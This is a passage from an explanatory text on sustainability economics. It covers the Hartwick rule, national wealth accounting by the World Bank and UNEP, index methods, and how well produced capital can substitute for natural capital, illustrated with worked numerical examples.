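The accounts can also record a loss when a generation consumes less than the island could sustain. Suppose the deposit holds 80 units, which would let the islanders consume about 4.25 forever. In the first year they consume 4.2 and invest only 0.8 out of a rent of 1, so net investment is minus 0.2. Their successors then live on 3.5 for a long time so that remote descendants can be much richer. Those descendants will use the mineral heavily, so its price is high today and the rent exceeds what the first generation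 invests.

This example needs a rather odd history, in which people live well, then frugally, then very well. Pezzey later proved that negative net investment does show that consumption is unsustainable if society maximises wellbeing discounted at a constant rate. So negative net investment is better evidence that consumption is unsustainable than positive net investment is that it is sustainable, but only under that assumption.

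### Trees and saws

Hartwick (1978), in *Investing Returns from Depleting Renewable Resource Stocks and Intergenerational Equity*, showed that his rule for minerals also works for stocks that grow back, such as forests and fish. People then have to invest the value of the stock's decline, net of regrowth.

Asheim and colleagues showed that the rule can work even if produced capital cannot replace nature, contrary to what critics of weak sustainability have often assumed. *The Hartwick Rule* (Asheim and Buchholz, 2000), an earlier version of the same work, uses an analogy from the economist Richard Norgaard, in which a society that lives off a forest may benefit its descendants more by letting trees grow than by collecting saws.

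In the corresponding model, output is limited by the capacity of the saws or the supply of wood, whichever is scarcer. Suppose a forest of size $N$ grows by $N(10 - N)$ units a year. Growth peaks at 25 units a year, when the forest's size is 5. At a size of 4 it grows by 24 units, so villagers who cut 24 a year keep it at that size and need only enough saws to cut that much. Neither stock changes, so net investment is zero, and consumption is constant. If they try to cut more than 25 a year indefinitely, the forest disappears, however many saws they own.

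Here the Hartwick rule leads to keeping the forest, as Daly would have recommended. Defenders of strong sustainability can therefore accept the rule, and it is not evidence for the weak sustainability view that machines can replace minerals. Machines replace minerals in the island example because the formula $K^a r^b$ assumes that they can.

### What else has to be true

The rule requires correct prices at every future date, including all external costs, which are the harms that people cause to others without paying for them. Suppose using the first year's mineral also destroys fisheries worth 0.5. Islanders who invest 1 then follow the rule at market prices but still run down their total capital by 0.5. *Sustainability criterion implied externality pricing for resource extraction* (2023) derives a modified rule that adds an external component to each resource's price. This component depends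 partly on cross-price elasticities, which measure how demand for one resource responds to the price of another. Applying the modified rule requires estimates of all these elasticities.

Capital must also last. Cheviakov and Hartwick (2009) found that a constant rate of decay in produced capital undermines the result. Suppose 2 per cent of the island's capital wears out each year. To increase their capital by 1 unit a year, the islanders must also replace what has worn out, which takes 1 unit in the first year and 2 by year 50. By year 150 they own 200 units and must replace 4 a year. Output is still 5 units a year, so replacing 4 and adding 1 leaves nothing to consume.

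A growing population causes a similar difficulty, because each newcomer reduces the capital per person. Asheim, Hartwick and Mitra (2020), in *Investment Rules and Time Invariance under Population Growth*, note that in a model like the island's, consumption per person cannot stay constant on an efficient path if the population grows at a steady percentage rate. It can stay constant only if the growth rate falls towards zero in a particular way. They propose a revised rule, under which people invest enough to make capital per person grow by the value of the resource used per person. This keeps net national product (output minus the resource used up) constant per person, but it does not generally keep consumption constant. They defend the rule partly on moral grounds, arguing that the living should make up for current population growth but need not protect later people from a future acceleration.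 Barry similarly holds that later generations must bear the consequences of their own growth.

Technology is the one condition whose failure could help later generations. Weitzman (1997), in *Sustainability and Technical Progress*, called the absence of technical progress by far the most restrictive assumption in models of this kind. He defined an economy's sustainability as the constant level of consumption that has the same present value as the consumption it will actually deliver. Without technical progress, this equals national income after subtracting worn-out capital and used-up nature. With progress, the income figure is too low by the fraction

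$$\frac{\lambda}{r - g}$$

where $\lambda$ is the yearly growth in productivity that new capital does not explain, $r$ now stands for the return on capital, and $g$ is the growth rate of net income. Weitzman used rough figures of 1, 5 and 2.5 per cent for an economy like the United States, which give a correction of 40 per cent. He thought that adjusting for depleted resources and environmental damage would lower American income by only about 2 per cent.

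If those numbers are roughly right, a country that follows the Hartwick rule may save far more than its successors need. But Weitzman warned that he was projecting crude current estimates indefinitely into the future and assuming that people already pay for all external costs. His measure is also an average over time. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, consumption a century from now counts for less than a hundredth as much as consumption today, so the average can be high even if later generations live in misery.

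### Prescription or description?

Many economists still see a practical use for the rule. *Measuring sustainability in the UN system of environmental economic accounting* (2015) argues that governments could implement it by tracking saving minus resource depletion, and that this would matter most in developing countries with large mining or oil industries. *Savings growth and the path of utility* (Hamilton and Withagen, 2007) extended the rule by linking changes in wellbeing to the growth of net investment, so the trend in saving matters as well as its level in a given year.

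Asheim and colleagues think the rule has little value as a prescription. To rely on it, a government would have to know that prices will be right at every future date, that later governments will keep following the rule, and that the resource stock is as large as it believes. A government that knew all this could work out a sustainable level of consumption directly. On the island, that calculation needs only the exponents, the amount of capital and the size of the deposit.

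They regard the rule as a description instead. If an economy with constant technology and population follows an efficient path on which everyone is equally well off forever, its net investment is zero at every moment. This result shows what such a path would look like, but a government cannot tell from it whether its economy is on one.

The island example supports them. If the islanders consume 5 a year and invest nothing, they use 1.25 units of the mineral annually and the deposit lasts 50 years. If they consume 5 and follow the Hartwick rule, it lasts 28. They do worse under the rule because they have to extract the mineral faster to supply investment as well as consumption. For a country that has already fixed how much it will extract, saving the rent is still sound advice, since its successors will have more capital than if it had spent the money. But the rule does not determine how much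 to extract. To set that amount, the country has to estimate the size of the deposit and decide how long it must last.

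## How do national wealth accounts add unlike stocks into one figure?

Hartwick's islanders had only two stocks, their capital and their mineral. A real country also has farmland, fisheries, roads, coal and the skills of its people, and hectares of farmland can't be added to tonnes of fish. A wealth account values every stock in money so that a government can see whether the total is growing or shrinking. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) does this for 151 countries from 1995 to 2020.

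### From a list of assets to wealth per head

Accountants begin by listing the assets to be counted, which the World Bank groups into five classes: produced capital, renewable natural capital, nonrenewable natural capital, human capital and net foreign assets (what residents own abroad minus what they owe to foreigners). Under international accounting rules, a natural resource counts only if someone owns it and benefits from it economically. This excludes the atmosphere, the high seas and any ore that costs too much to mine. The Bank includes some things these rules leave out, such as human capital and the protection that mangroves give to coasts.

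The next step is to measure quantities, such as barrels of oil, tonnes of fish and numbers of workers, adjusted for their schooling. Some of these measures are rough. The Bank measures farmland by area alone, so the quantity figures do not fall when a field loses nutrients but stays the same size.

The accountants then need prices, but most natural assets are rarely sold, so the Bank estimates their value from the rent they earn. Suppose a fishery earns 10 million euros a year after all costs. The Bank assumes that a renewable resource will earn the same rent for 100 years, and it discounts future rents at 4 per cent a year, which makes the fishery worth about 245 million. An oilfield that earns the same rent but will be empty in 20 years is worth about 136 million. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the fishery would be worth 431 million and the oilfield 164 million. The choice of rate therefore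 affects how much natural assets count in the total, and how much each counts relative to the others.

The Bank values human capital similarly, by discounting the lifetime earnings today's workers can expect. Where data are missing, it uses rules of thumb. For example, it values urban land at 24 per cent of produced capital in every country and every year, though it concedes that the evidence increasingly contradicts this.

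Finally, the accountants add up the values, remove the effect of inflation and divide by the population.

### Why a rising total should mean rising wellbeing

Partha Dasgupta, Karl-Göran Mäler and Kenneth Arrow supplied the theory behind these accounts. Let $V$ be the wellbeing of present and future people, added up over time with a discount on later wellbeing. $V$ depends on the stocks that people have now, $K_1, K_2$ and so on, and on the date. Its rate of change is

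$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \sum_i p_i \frac{dK_i}{dt} + \frac{\partial V}{\partial t}$$

where $p_i$ is the shadow price of stock $i$, the amount by which one more unit of it would raise $V$. The sum is net investment. If a country loses 10 units of forest with a shadow price of 3 and gains 20 machines with a shadow price of 2, net investment is plus 10. The last term covers whatever changes with time alone, such as foreign inventions or the world price of a country's exports. If that term is zero, wellbeing across generations rises exactly when net investment is positive.

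This is hard to dispute because it follows almost directly from the definition of a shadow price. The result holds even if the economy is badly run, provided the prices reflect what that economy will do with its forests.

The claim holds only if the list of stocks is complete and the changes are small, since the price of one more hectare of forest is a poor guide to the value lost with the last one. Using wealth per head instead of total wealth requires further assumptions, including that doubling a country's population and all its stocks would leave each person as well off as before. This is doubtful where a growing population shares a single river or a stable climate.

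$V$ is also a discounted sum, so it can rise even if some distant generation is ruined. The World Bank therefore calls non-declining wealth per head a minimum requirement for sustainable development, not a sufficient one. It also regards only changes in wealth as meaningful. The absolute level has no clear interpretation, because a country with zero wealth would have no future opportunities.

### Three estimates of the same thing

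The World Bank's older measure, adjusted net savings, estimates net investment (genuine savings) without valuing whole stocks. It starts with what a country saves, subtracts the wear on produced capital, adds spending on education, and subtracts resource depletion and pollution damage. For example, if a country saves 20 per cent of its income, and wear subtracts 12 points, education adds 4, depletion subtracts 6 and pollution subtracts 2, its adjusted net savings are 4 per cent of income.

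The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) instead estimates stocks of produced, human and natural capital, which it calls inclusive wealth. Its *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* covers 163 countries from 1990 to 2019. The adjusted net savings figures in the table below come from *Challenges of wealth-based sustainability metrics* (McLaughlin, Ducoing and Hanley, 2024), which compares all three measures.

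| | Adjusted net savings | UNEP's inclusive wealth | World Bank's wealth accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1995–2014 | 1990–2019 | 1995–2020 |
| Main result | Negative in 37 of 156 countries | Total up 49%, per head down 5% | Per head up 21% |
| Natural capital | Counts yearly depletion, not the stock | Total down over 28%, per head down over 50% | Renewable down over 20% per head, nonrenewable down 2.5% |
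| Main omissions | New discoveries, natural growth of renewable stocks | Foreign assets, most ecosystem services | Fresh water as a separate asset, the atmosphere, solar and wind resources |

UNEP and the World Bank agree that natural capital per head has fallen, but they disagree about whether total wealth per head has fallen too. Part of the difference comes from the weight they give to nature, which makes up about 18 per cent of wealth in UNEP's accounts and 8 per cent in the World Bank's. The Bank found that human capital, which makes up 60 per cent of total wealth in its accounts, grew by 9 per cent per head, and that produced capital grew by 47 per cent.

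McLaughlin and colleagues compared earlier editions of the World Bank and UNEP accounts for the 128 countries that both covered from 1995 to 2014. In 34 countries, wealth per head rose in the World Bank's account but fell in UNEP's, and in five the reverse was true. Qatar's wealth per head grew by 3.51 per cent a year in one account and shrank by 4.72 per cent a year in the other.

UNEP and the World Bank agree closely on produced capital, which they estimate by the same method. UNEP's growth rates for it account for about 80 per cent of the variation in the World Bank's. The figure is about 3 per cent for human capital and 0.2 per cent for natural capital. So the accounts are most reliable for the assets governments could already measure. McLaughlin and colleagues call for a common standard, like the one countries use for GDP. They also think many results are too close to zero for either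 organisation to be confident whether they are positive or negative.

The World Bank's report finds that GDP per head grew while wealth per head fell in 15 per cent of countries, but the Bank's online summary of the same edition, *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* (2024), puts the share at more than 25 per cent.

### Totals and shares

A country's total wealth can grow while its wealth per head falls. In Sub-Saharan Africa, produced capital rose by 129 per cent between 1995 and 2020, but by only 17 per cent per head. In McLaughlin and colleagues' comparison, the World Bank's figures show total wealth falling in 4 countries and wealth per head falling in 17. UNEP's figures show falls in 7 and 44 countries respectively.

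UNEP's main result, a 5 per cent fall in wealth per head, shows how unreliable a per-head figure can be. UNEP reports that the world's population grew by 45 per cent, from 5.3 billion in 1990 to 7.7 billion in 2019. If total wealth grew by 49 per cent, wealth per head should have risen by about 3 per cent. Averaging the growth rates of individual countries, rather than dividing world wealth by world population, might explain the gap. The natural capital figures are consistent, since a total decline of 28 per cent does imply that each person's share has halved.

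The per-head figure better shows what each person inherits. But population growth can lower it just as overconsumption can, so anyone who shares Barry's view of population growth would want to see both figures.

### The Törnqvist index

Prices can also drive the total up while the assets themselves shrink. Earlier editions of the World Bank's accounts dealt with this by adjusting wealth for the general price level of a country's output. For an oil exporter, that price level depends heavily on the price of oil, which says little about how much oil is left. The 2024 edition starts from the quantities instead. It combines them with an index that bears the name of Leo Törnqvist, a Finnish statistician who published on price indexes in 1936:

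$$\frac{Q_t}{Q_{t-1}} = \prod_a \left(\frac{q_{a,t}}{q_{a,t-1}}\right)^{\theta_a}$$

Here $q_{a,t}$ is the quantity of asset $a$ in year $t$, and $\theta_a$ is the asset's share of total value, averaged over the two years. The accountants raise each asset's growth factor to the power of its share and multiply the results. They repeat this for every pair of consecutive years and multiply the yearly results together, so economists call the index "chained".

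The World Bank illustrates the method with an imaginary country that has only farmland and oil. Between 1995 and 2020, its farmland grows by about 8 per cent and its oil reserves shrink by about 10 per cent. At current prices, its wealth rises from 71 billion to 252 billion dollars, but apart from the growth in farmland, that increase comes from prices. On the index, its wealth falls by about 5 per cent because oil makes up the larger part of it.

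The result depends heavily on the shares. Suppose that produced capital rises by 50 per cent and natural capital falls by 40 per cent, and that their average shares are 85 and 15 per cent. For simplicity, treat the whole change as one step:

$$1.5^{0.85} \times 0.6^{0.15} = 1.411 \times 0.926 = 1.307$$

Wealth has risen by about 31 per cent. With equal shares, the same physical changes give $1.5^{0.5} \times 0.6^{0.5} = 0.949$, a fall of about 5 per cent.

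| Average share of natural capital | Change in wealth |
|---|---|
| 8% (as in the World Bank's accounts) | +39% |
| 15% | +31% |
| 18% (as in UNEP's accounts) | +27% |
| 44% | 0 |
| 50% | −5% |

In this example, a country could lose two fifths of its natural capital and still record a gain if natural capital made up no more than 44 per cent of its total wealth.

The index accounts for scarcity if prices reflect it. If natural capital is half of all wealth both before and after these changes, its price relative to that of produced capital must have risen by a factor of 2.5. A simple sum at the old prices would show wealth rising by 5 per cent, but the index shows a 5 per cent fall because it reflects the increased scarcity of natural capital.

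But prices don't always respond in this way. When a sea is overfished, crews use more fuel and time for each tonne they land, so the rent can shrink along with the stock. The fish then get less weight in the index as they become scarcer. The World Bank found that marine fish stocks fell by more than 45 per cent per head, and their share of renewable natural capital is now close to zero. Even if that share had been 1 per cent throughout, a 45 per cent fall would have lowered the index by only about 0.04 per cent, because renewable natural capital is 6 per cent of wealth.

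The World Bank acknowledges that its method implicitly treats all assets as highly substitutable, which is unlikely to be true as natural resources run down. It has experimented with adjustments that raise nature's share of wealth, but the published trend still uses the ordinary weights. A 21 per cent rise in wealth per head is therefore good evidence that people have accumulated machines, buildings and skills, but much weaker evidence that these can make up for the loss of nature.

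### Did genuine savings predict what happened next?

Economists can test the theory against historical data. If the prices are correct, a country's net investment today should equal the present value of all later changes in its consumption, so each extra euro of net investment should raise that present value by one euro.

Susana Ferreira, Kirk Hamilton and Jeffrey Vincent (2008), in *Comprehensive Wealth and Future Consumption*, tested how well savings predicted later consumption in 64 developing countries. Deducting the depletion of natural resources from savings improved the predictions, but a further correction for population growth made little difference. This supports deducting depletion, at least in poorer countries.

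The measure's predictions have been less accurate for rich countries. McLaughlin and colleagues cite Ferreira and Vincent (2005), who attributed this to the absence of any measure of technical progress. In *Testing genuine savings as a forward-looking indicator of future well-being*, Greasley and colleagues (2014) studied Britain over more than two centuries and found a positive relation between savings and later consumption. The relation became stronger when they added the value of technical progress, as Weitzman's argument would suggest.

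McLaughlin and colleagues' 2024 appraisal compares the signals that governments receive but does not test whether any of them proved correct. This makes the disagreement between UNEP and the World Bank harder to settle, because most of the period their accounts concern is still to come.

The historical tests measure success by consumption, so they count a correct forecast that a country would grow richer as a success even if the country lost its wild rivers. They also cannot show how the measure would perform after a loss larger than any in the sample.

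### Norway, the United Kingdom and Nauru

Norway comes close to following the Hartwick rule for oil. The government puts its net petroleum revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and it generally spends only the return it expects the fund to earn. This converts undersea oil into shares and bonds, which later generations can sell or keep for income.

The World Bank counts the fund among Norway's net foreign assets, and adjusted net savings include the money as part of national saving. UNEP's three kinds of capital include the oil but no foreign assets, so its accounts record the oil Norway extracts but omit the fund that replaces it. This may also partly explain why McLaughlin and colleagues found that countries with large oil and gas rents had slower wealth growth in UNEP's figures but not in the World Bank's.

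The United Kingdom, like Norway, drew oil and gas from the North Sea, but it treated the revenue as ordinary government income instead of creating a national fund. In a wealth account, the absence of a fund does not by itself show that the country failed to replace the oil, though critics often present British policy as the opposite of Norway's. If the revenue had allowed lower taxes, households could have replaced the oil by investing the extra income, but not by spending it on holidays. An accountant has to look at saving in the whole economy, and even then cannot easily tell how much people would have saved without the oil.

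Mining companies, and later the government, dug up the phosphate that covered most of Nauru, a small Pacific island. Nauru put part of the proceeds into trust funds. By the early 2000s, bad investments, heavy spending and borrowing had used up most of the money, and much of the island's interior was bare rock that nobody could farm.

While the trusts were growing, an account that valued their purchases at cost would have shown property replacing phosphate. The loss would have appeared only later, when the investments failed. Nauru's future generations therefore depended on every later government managing the money well, whereas preserving the soil would only have required leaving it undisturbed.

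### Depletion in the new national accounts

Most governments still judge their economies by GDP, which counts the sale of a mineral as output but deducts nothing for the depletion of the deposit. The *2025 System of National Accounts*, the latest edition of the international rules for these statistics, treats depletion as a cost of production, like the wear on a machine. Under the previous edition, from 2008, depletion reduced a country's balance sheet but not its income.

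Suppose a country's mines add 100 million euros to its output in a year. Their equipment loses 10 million in value, and extraction reduces the value of the remaining ore by 30 million. GDP includes the full 100 million under both the old and new rules, so a government that watches only GDP will see no change. Net domestic product, which is GDP minus the capital used up in producing it, included 90 million under the old rules and includes 60 million under the new ones, which also subtract the ore's lost value.

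The new edition also adds renewable energy resources to the balance sheet, according to the World Bank, and recommends estimates of human capital as an extension to the main accounts. The deduction for depletion covers only resources within the accounting rules, so it excludes a wetland that nobody owns or earns money from. Countries can record damage to such places in separate ecosystem accounts, which compare an ecosystem's condition with a chosen reference state.

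The United Nations is also looking for measures to use alongside GDP. In *Our Common Agenda* (2021), the Secretary-General urged governments to begin ecosystem accounting and to consider alternatives such as UNEP's Inclusive Wealth Index. In the Pact for the Future (2024), member states asked for an expert group to recommend a limited number of indicators that complement GDP. Neither document requires countries to deduct depletion from their quarterly growth figures.

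## How far can produced goods replace what nature provides?

Any rule that lets new machines or schools make up for lost nature, such as the Hartwick rule or a wealth index, depends on how easily they can replace what nature provides. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is how much people change the mix of two things they use when one becomes more expensive relative to the other. If the price of energy rises by 10 per cent relative to that of machinery, and factories respond by using 5 per cent more machinery for each unit of energy, their elasticity is about 0.5. It would be zero if they could not change the mix at all, as when every lorry needs exactly one driver, and infinite if the two inputs were interchangeable.

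The usual formula for studying this keeps the elasticity, $\sigma$, constant:

$$Y = \left(a K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a) R^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $Y$ is output, $K$ is produced capital, $R$ is the amount of a natural resource used that year, and $a$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The formula is undefined when $\sigma$ is exactly 1, but as $\sigma$ approaches 1 it converges to $K^a R^{1-a}$, the kind of formula used for Hartwick's island.

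### Above 1, at 1 and below 1

An economy with $a = 0.5$ that uses 100 units of capital and 100 units of a mineral each year produces 100 units of output, whatever its elasticity. The table shows how much capital it would need to keep producing 100 units with less of the mineral.

| Mineral used per year | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| 25 | 225 | 400 | No amount is enough |
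| 1 | 361 | 10,000 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | 400 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, people can produce without the mineral. At an elasticity of 2, each unit of capital yields a quarter of a unit of output on its own, so 400 units of capital can produce 100 units of output.

At an elasticity of exactly 1, people always need some of the mineral, but a tiny amount will do if they have enough capital. As on the island, a finite deposit can then support constant consumption forever only if capital's exponent exceeds the mineral's.

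If the elasticity is below 1, each unit of the mineral can yield only a limited amount of output, however many machines people own. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit in this example is two units of output, so the island's 62.5 units of mineral could never yield more than 125 units in total. Islanders who consumed 4 units a year, and finally consumed their 50 units of capital as well, would have nothing left within 44 years. No constant level of consumption can last forever in such an economy unless technology keeps improving. If the resource grows back, the limit applies to each year's output rather than to total output over all time.

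In the table's top row, one more unit of capital makes up for one unit less of the mineral in all three economies. A shadow price describes an exchange of this size, so even a correct price for a hectare of forest doesn't show whether machines could replace every forest or hardly any.

### In the factory and in people's lives

The World Bank's 2024 wealth report has a chapter on limited substitutability, which follows a background paper by Sjak Smulders and Daan van Soest (2023) in separating two elasticities. The elasticity in production describes how well other inputs can replace nature in making something, as when a farmer spreads fertiliser on poor soil. The elasticity in consumption describes how far people will accept other goods in place of nature, such as a cinema ticket instead of a walk in the woods. The two can differ widely. For example, synthetic timber might be a perfect substitute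 for wood in manufacturing, even if people would not accept a plastic forest in place of a real one.

Smulders and van Soest found that when inputs are poor substitutes for each other, growth ultimately depends on whichever input is in shortest supply. They also found that the gap between the prices accountants use and true shadow prices widens as substitution gets harder. A wealth account is therefore least accurate for the assets that are hardest to replace.

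Losing nature can also make the goods meant to replace it less productive. Richard Damania and colleagues (2023), whose work the World Bank summarises, linked deforestation maps to health data for 700,000 children in 46 countries. Where people had cleared forest upstream, more children under five downstream had diarrhoeal disease, and more children exposed early in life were stunted. Stunting tends to reduce people's productivity as adults. A town that sells its forest to build a school may therefore overvalue the school if it assumes the pupils will be healthy.

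People may also find some of nature's benefits harder to replace than others. In *Use and non-use value of nature and the social cost of carbon*, Bastien-Olvera and Moore modelled market goods as fairly close substitutes for the ecosystem services people use, but as weaker substitutes for the value people place on nature's mere existence. This fits Sen's example of the owl, but they assumed the difference and did not measure it.

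### Why scarce nature should gain in value

The same formula can describe wellbeing, with produced goods $C$ and a natural good $E$ in place of capital and the mineral. The value of one more unit of the natural good, in terms of produced goods, is the ratio of what each adds to wellbeing:

$$p = \frac{1-a}{a}\left(\frac{C}{E}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

If $C$ grows at the rate $g_C$ and $E$ at the rate $g_E$, the ratio $C/E$ grows at $g_C - g_E$. The value of the natural good therefore grows at

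$$\frac{\dot p}{p} = \frac{g_C - g_E}{\sigma}$$

Economists call this the relative-price effect. If produced goods grow by 2 per cent a year and the natural good shrinks by 0.5 per cent, their growth rates differ by 2.5 percentage points.

| Elasticity | Yearly rise in value per unit | Value in 50 years of a service worth €100 now | Total value of nature relative to produced goods |
|---|---|---|---|
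| 0.5 | 5% | €1,147 | Rises |
| 1 | 2.5% | €344 | Stays the same |
| 2 | 1.25% | €186 | Falls |

A government that keeps the value at €100 is treating nature and produced goods as perfect substitutes. Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues write in *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (*Science*, 2024) that most official guidance on public projects does this. They propose a default elasticity of 1, so that the value of an unchanging ecosystem rises in line with incomes. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year and the government discounts the future at 2 per cent a year, the two rates cancel out. A century of benefits is then worth 100 times this year's benefit, compared with about 43 times if the value is held constant, an increase of 131 per cent.

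The increase is larger for an ecosystem in decline, but its size depends heavily on the measure of decline. It is just over 140 per cent if Drupp and colleagues assume that nature shrinks as fast as the world's forest area, and more than 1,200 per cent if they use the Living Planet Index, a measure of biodiversity.

Accountants can get the same result by discounting natural goods at a lower rate. The World Bank tried this with a rate of 2 per cent for renewable natural capital, adjusted for relative growth, and 4 per cent for everything else. This doubled the share of renewable natural capital in global wealth, adding 6 percentage points in 2020. It also lowered measured growth in wealth per head between 1995 and 2020 from 21.4 to 17.7 per cent. The Bank presents these figures as indicative. The lower rate makes the loss of nature count for more, but large enough gains in other forms of wealth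 can still outweigh it.

### What people say they would pay

Applying the relative-price effect requires an estimate of the elasticity of substitution. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, estimated it indirectly from surveys that ask people what they would pay for improvements such as a cleaner river. If produced goods were good substitutes for a cleaner river, people with many produced goods would offer little more for it than people with few. Under the constant-elasticity formula, the elasticity of substitution is 1 divided by the percentage rise in willingness to pay that goes with a 1 per cent rise in income.

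Researchers collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay for ecosystem services from 396 studies in 74 countries. Willingness to pay was 0.59 per cent higher when income was 1 per cent higher, which implies an elasticity of substitution between ecosystem services and produced goods of 1.70 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.38 to 2.22). They combined this result with growth rates for incomes and ecosystems, and estimated that the relative value of ecosystem services rises by about 1.7 per cent a year. On this basis, the World Bank should raise its valuation of forests' non-timber services by about 40 per cent.

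These estimates are still changing. The World Bank's chapter relied on an earlier draft, in which the elasticity was 1.3 and the increase for forests was 52 per cent. In the later version, dropping most of the statistical controls raises the elasticity from 1.70 to about 2.6. The separate estimates for Asia, North America and South America are not statistically significant.

The elasticity of 1.70 measures substitution at the margin, so it doesn't show that people could live well with no nature at all, even though a value above 1 might seem to imply that. When a survey offered several sizes of environmental change, Drupp and colleagues used the smallest because it was closest to what respondents knew. Of the main services, water purification and waste treatment were the easiest to replace, with an elasticity of about 2.3, and spiritual and religious values were the hardest, at about 1.1.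 These answers depend on what respondents understand about ecosystems, so although they can show that people are attached to a sacred grove, they can't show whether a treatment plant could do what a watershed does.

Uncertainty about the elasticity is itself a reason to value nature more highly. If the elasticity is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2, the expected value in 50 years of the €100 service in the table is about €667, compared with €269 using the average elasticity of 1.25. *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability* (Gollier, 2019) develops the formal theory for an economy in which both growth and the elasticity change unpredictably.

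### What factories did when energy became dearer

Research on substitution in production grew rapidly after the 1973 oil crisis, as economists studied whether firms could replace energy with capital. Some early studies found that the two were substitutes and others that they were complements. Cohen, Hepburn and Teytelboym (2018), in *Is Natural Capital Really Substitutable?*, attribute much of this conflict to the early studies' measure of substitution, which becomes erratic when an input is a small part of total costs, as energy usually is. In 1995 Thompson and Taylor recalculated the results using the change in the ratio of capital to energy when energy becomes more expensive, and found that the two were substitutes in 144 of 148 cases.

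That is weaker support for weak sustainability than it sounds, because "substitutes" in this literature means only that the elasticity is above zero. For a finite resource, the important threshold is 1. Cohen and colleagues consider a study of Canadian industry by Dissou and Ghazal (2010) the most robust they reviewed. Its elasticities between capital and energy range from 0.13 to 0.69 in metals and from 0.16 to 0.53 in cement. Canadian firms can therefore save some energy by buying better equipment, but on these figures no amount of equipment would let them do without energy.

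Estimates for land are less reliable. Markandya and Galinato (2007), in *How substitutable is natural capital?*, compared countries and found an elasticity of 1.14 between land resources and a bundle of produced and human capital. Cohen and colleagues object that many other differences between countries, such as regulation, also affect land use. National figures are also misleading because they reflect changes in a country's mix of industries. A country that closes its steelworks and opens banks will use less energy per unit of capital, even if its furnaces have not become more efficient.

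Cohen and colleagues also concluded from engineering evidence that substitutability is probably low to moderate in industrial energy use and farming. They note that industry's demand for energy grew by 79 per cent between 1973 and 2014 despite steady gains in efficiency. This is weak evidence about substitution, since firms that can easily replace energy may still use more of it if their sales grow fast enough. Their evidence on farming is more direct. Yields in the United States and western Europe are already close to what farmers can achieve with current methods, so further increases may be expensive.

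Substitution tends to be easier between different sources of the same thing. A country can replace coal power by building wind farms, even though a coal-fired power station can't burn anything else without a costly rebuild. In a study of 26 countries that Cohen and colleagues rate highly, Papageorgiou, Saam and Schulte (2017) found that clean energy replaces dirty energy fairly well. Research on business inputs shows a similar pattern. *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) cites an estimate by Atalay (2017) that the elasticity of substitution between the different inputs American industries buy is less than 0.2, and a study of Japanese firms after an earthquake that found an elasticity of 1.2 between individual suppliers.

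Benmir and Mori (2025) estimated elasticities for natural capital in a model of the whole economy, in which rising temperatures damage the natural resources that producers use. Including these resources raised the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of emissions, by about 12 per cent. Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues cite research in which ignoring the relative-price effect understates that cost by more than 50 per cent. That research treats nature as something people value directly, while Benmir and Mori treat it as an input to production. The choice between the two elasticities can therefore greatly affect the estimated social cost of carbon. Benmir and Mori also report that their result is highly sensitive to the elasticity.

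### Coal and phosphorus

Predictions that resources would run out have a poor record. The World Bank cites Thomas Malthus on farmland, William Stanley Jevons on coal in 1865, and *The Limits to Growth* on minerals in 1972. Each time, rising prices and better technology led people to use less of the scarce resource or find another. This record is the best argument for weak sustainability, since it shows that people usually underestimate what later generations will invent.

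But Britain replaced its coal with oil and gas, which are also natural capital, as well as with machines. This history is better evidence that one natural resource can replace another than that produced capital can replace natural resources as a whole. Coal also had owners and a market price, so anyone who found an alternative could profit from it. Nobody profits from finding a substitute for a stable climate unless governments put a price on damaging it.

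The case for limits rests on physics. On Hartwick's island, yearly use of the mineral falls from 1.25 units to 0.08 over 150 years while output stays the same. If the mineral were phosphate and the output were bread, the islanders would eventually be baking the same number of loaves with about a sixteenth of the phosphorus. Better farming could reduce waste and recycling could recover some phosphorus, but wheat cannot grow without it, and recycling takes energy and never recovers everything. Total output can still grow, an economist may reply, because it is measured in value, and music lessons and software add value while using very little material. But that growth does not reduce the amount of bread people need.

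When the elasticity is 0.5, technical progress could overcome the limit only if it continued forever. To keep producing 4 units a year from their 62.5 units of mineral, the islanders would need to make each unit go more than 3.2 per cent further every year. After a century, one unit would have to do the work that about 23 did at the start. For comparison, the energy that industry needs per unit of output falls by about 1 to 1.5 per cent a year, according to Cohen and colleagues.

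### Fish, boats and tractors

Even if produced goods have the same value as what they replace in nature, they may leave later generations with more risk. Figge showed this with portfolio theory, which investors use to choose a mix of shares. When one share does badly, another may do well, so a mixed portfolio is usually less risky than the individual shares in it.

In Figge's example, if a society keeps all its natural capital in one form, the yield has a variance of 10, where variance measures how widely the yield swings around its average. If the society spreads the same total over several forms whose yields are unrelated, the variance is 10 divided by the number of forms, so with ten forms it is 1. If the society then converts nine of those forms into more of the tenth, at equal value, the total in its accounts stays the same, but the variance rises back to 10.

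The benefit of holding several forms of capital depends on whether their yields move together. Fishing boats are useless without fish, so a country gains little safety from owning both. It would gain more from owning boats and tractors, or fish and game, because a bad year for one doesn't make a bad year for the other much more likely. If the yields of every pair of forms had a correlation of 0.3, the variance in Figge's example could not fall below 3, however many forms the society held.

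Figge accepts the main premise of the weak view, that people can replace one form of capital with another, but still finds a reason to limit replacement. The argument favours variety rather than nature in particular, so a country that owned only forests could reduce its risk by selling some timber and building a factory. The calculation also requires a lot of information, since 100 forms of capital have 4,950 pairs of yields to compare. Figge suggests that it is enough to know how each form's yield moves with the yield of the whole portfolio.

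### Estimating the last part from the first

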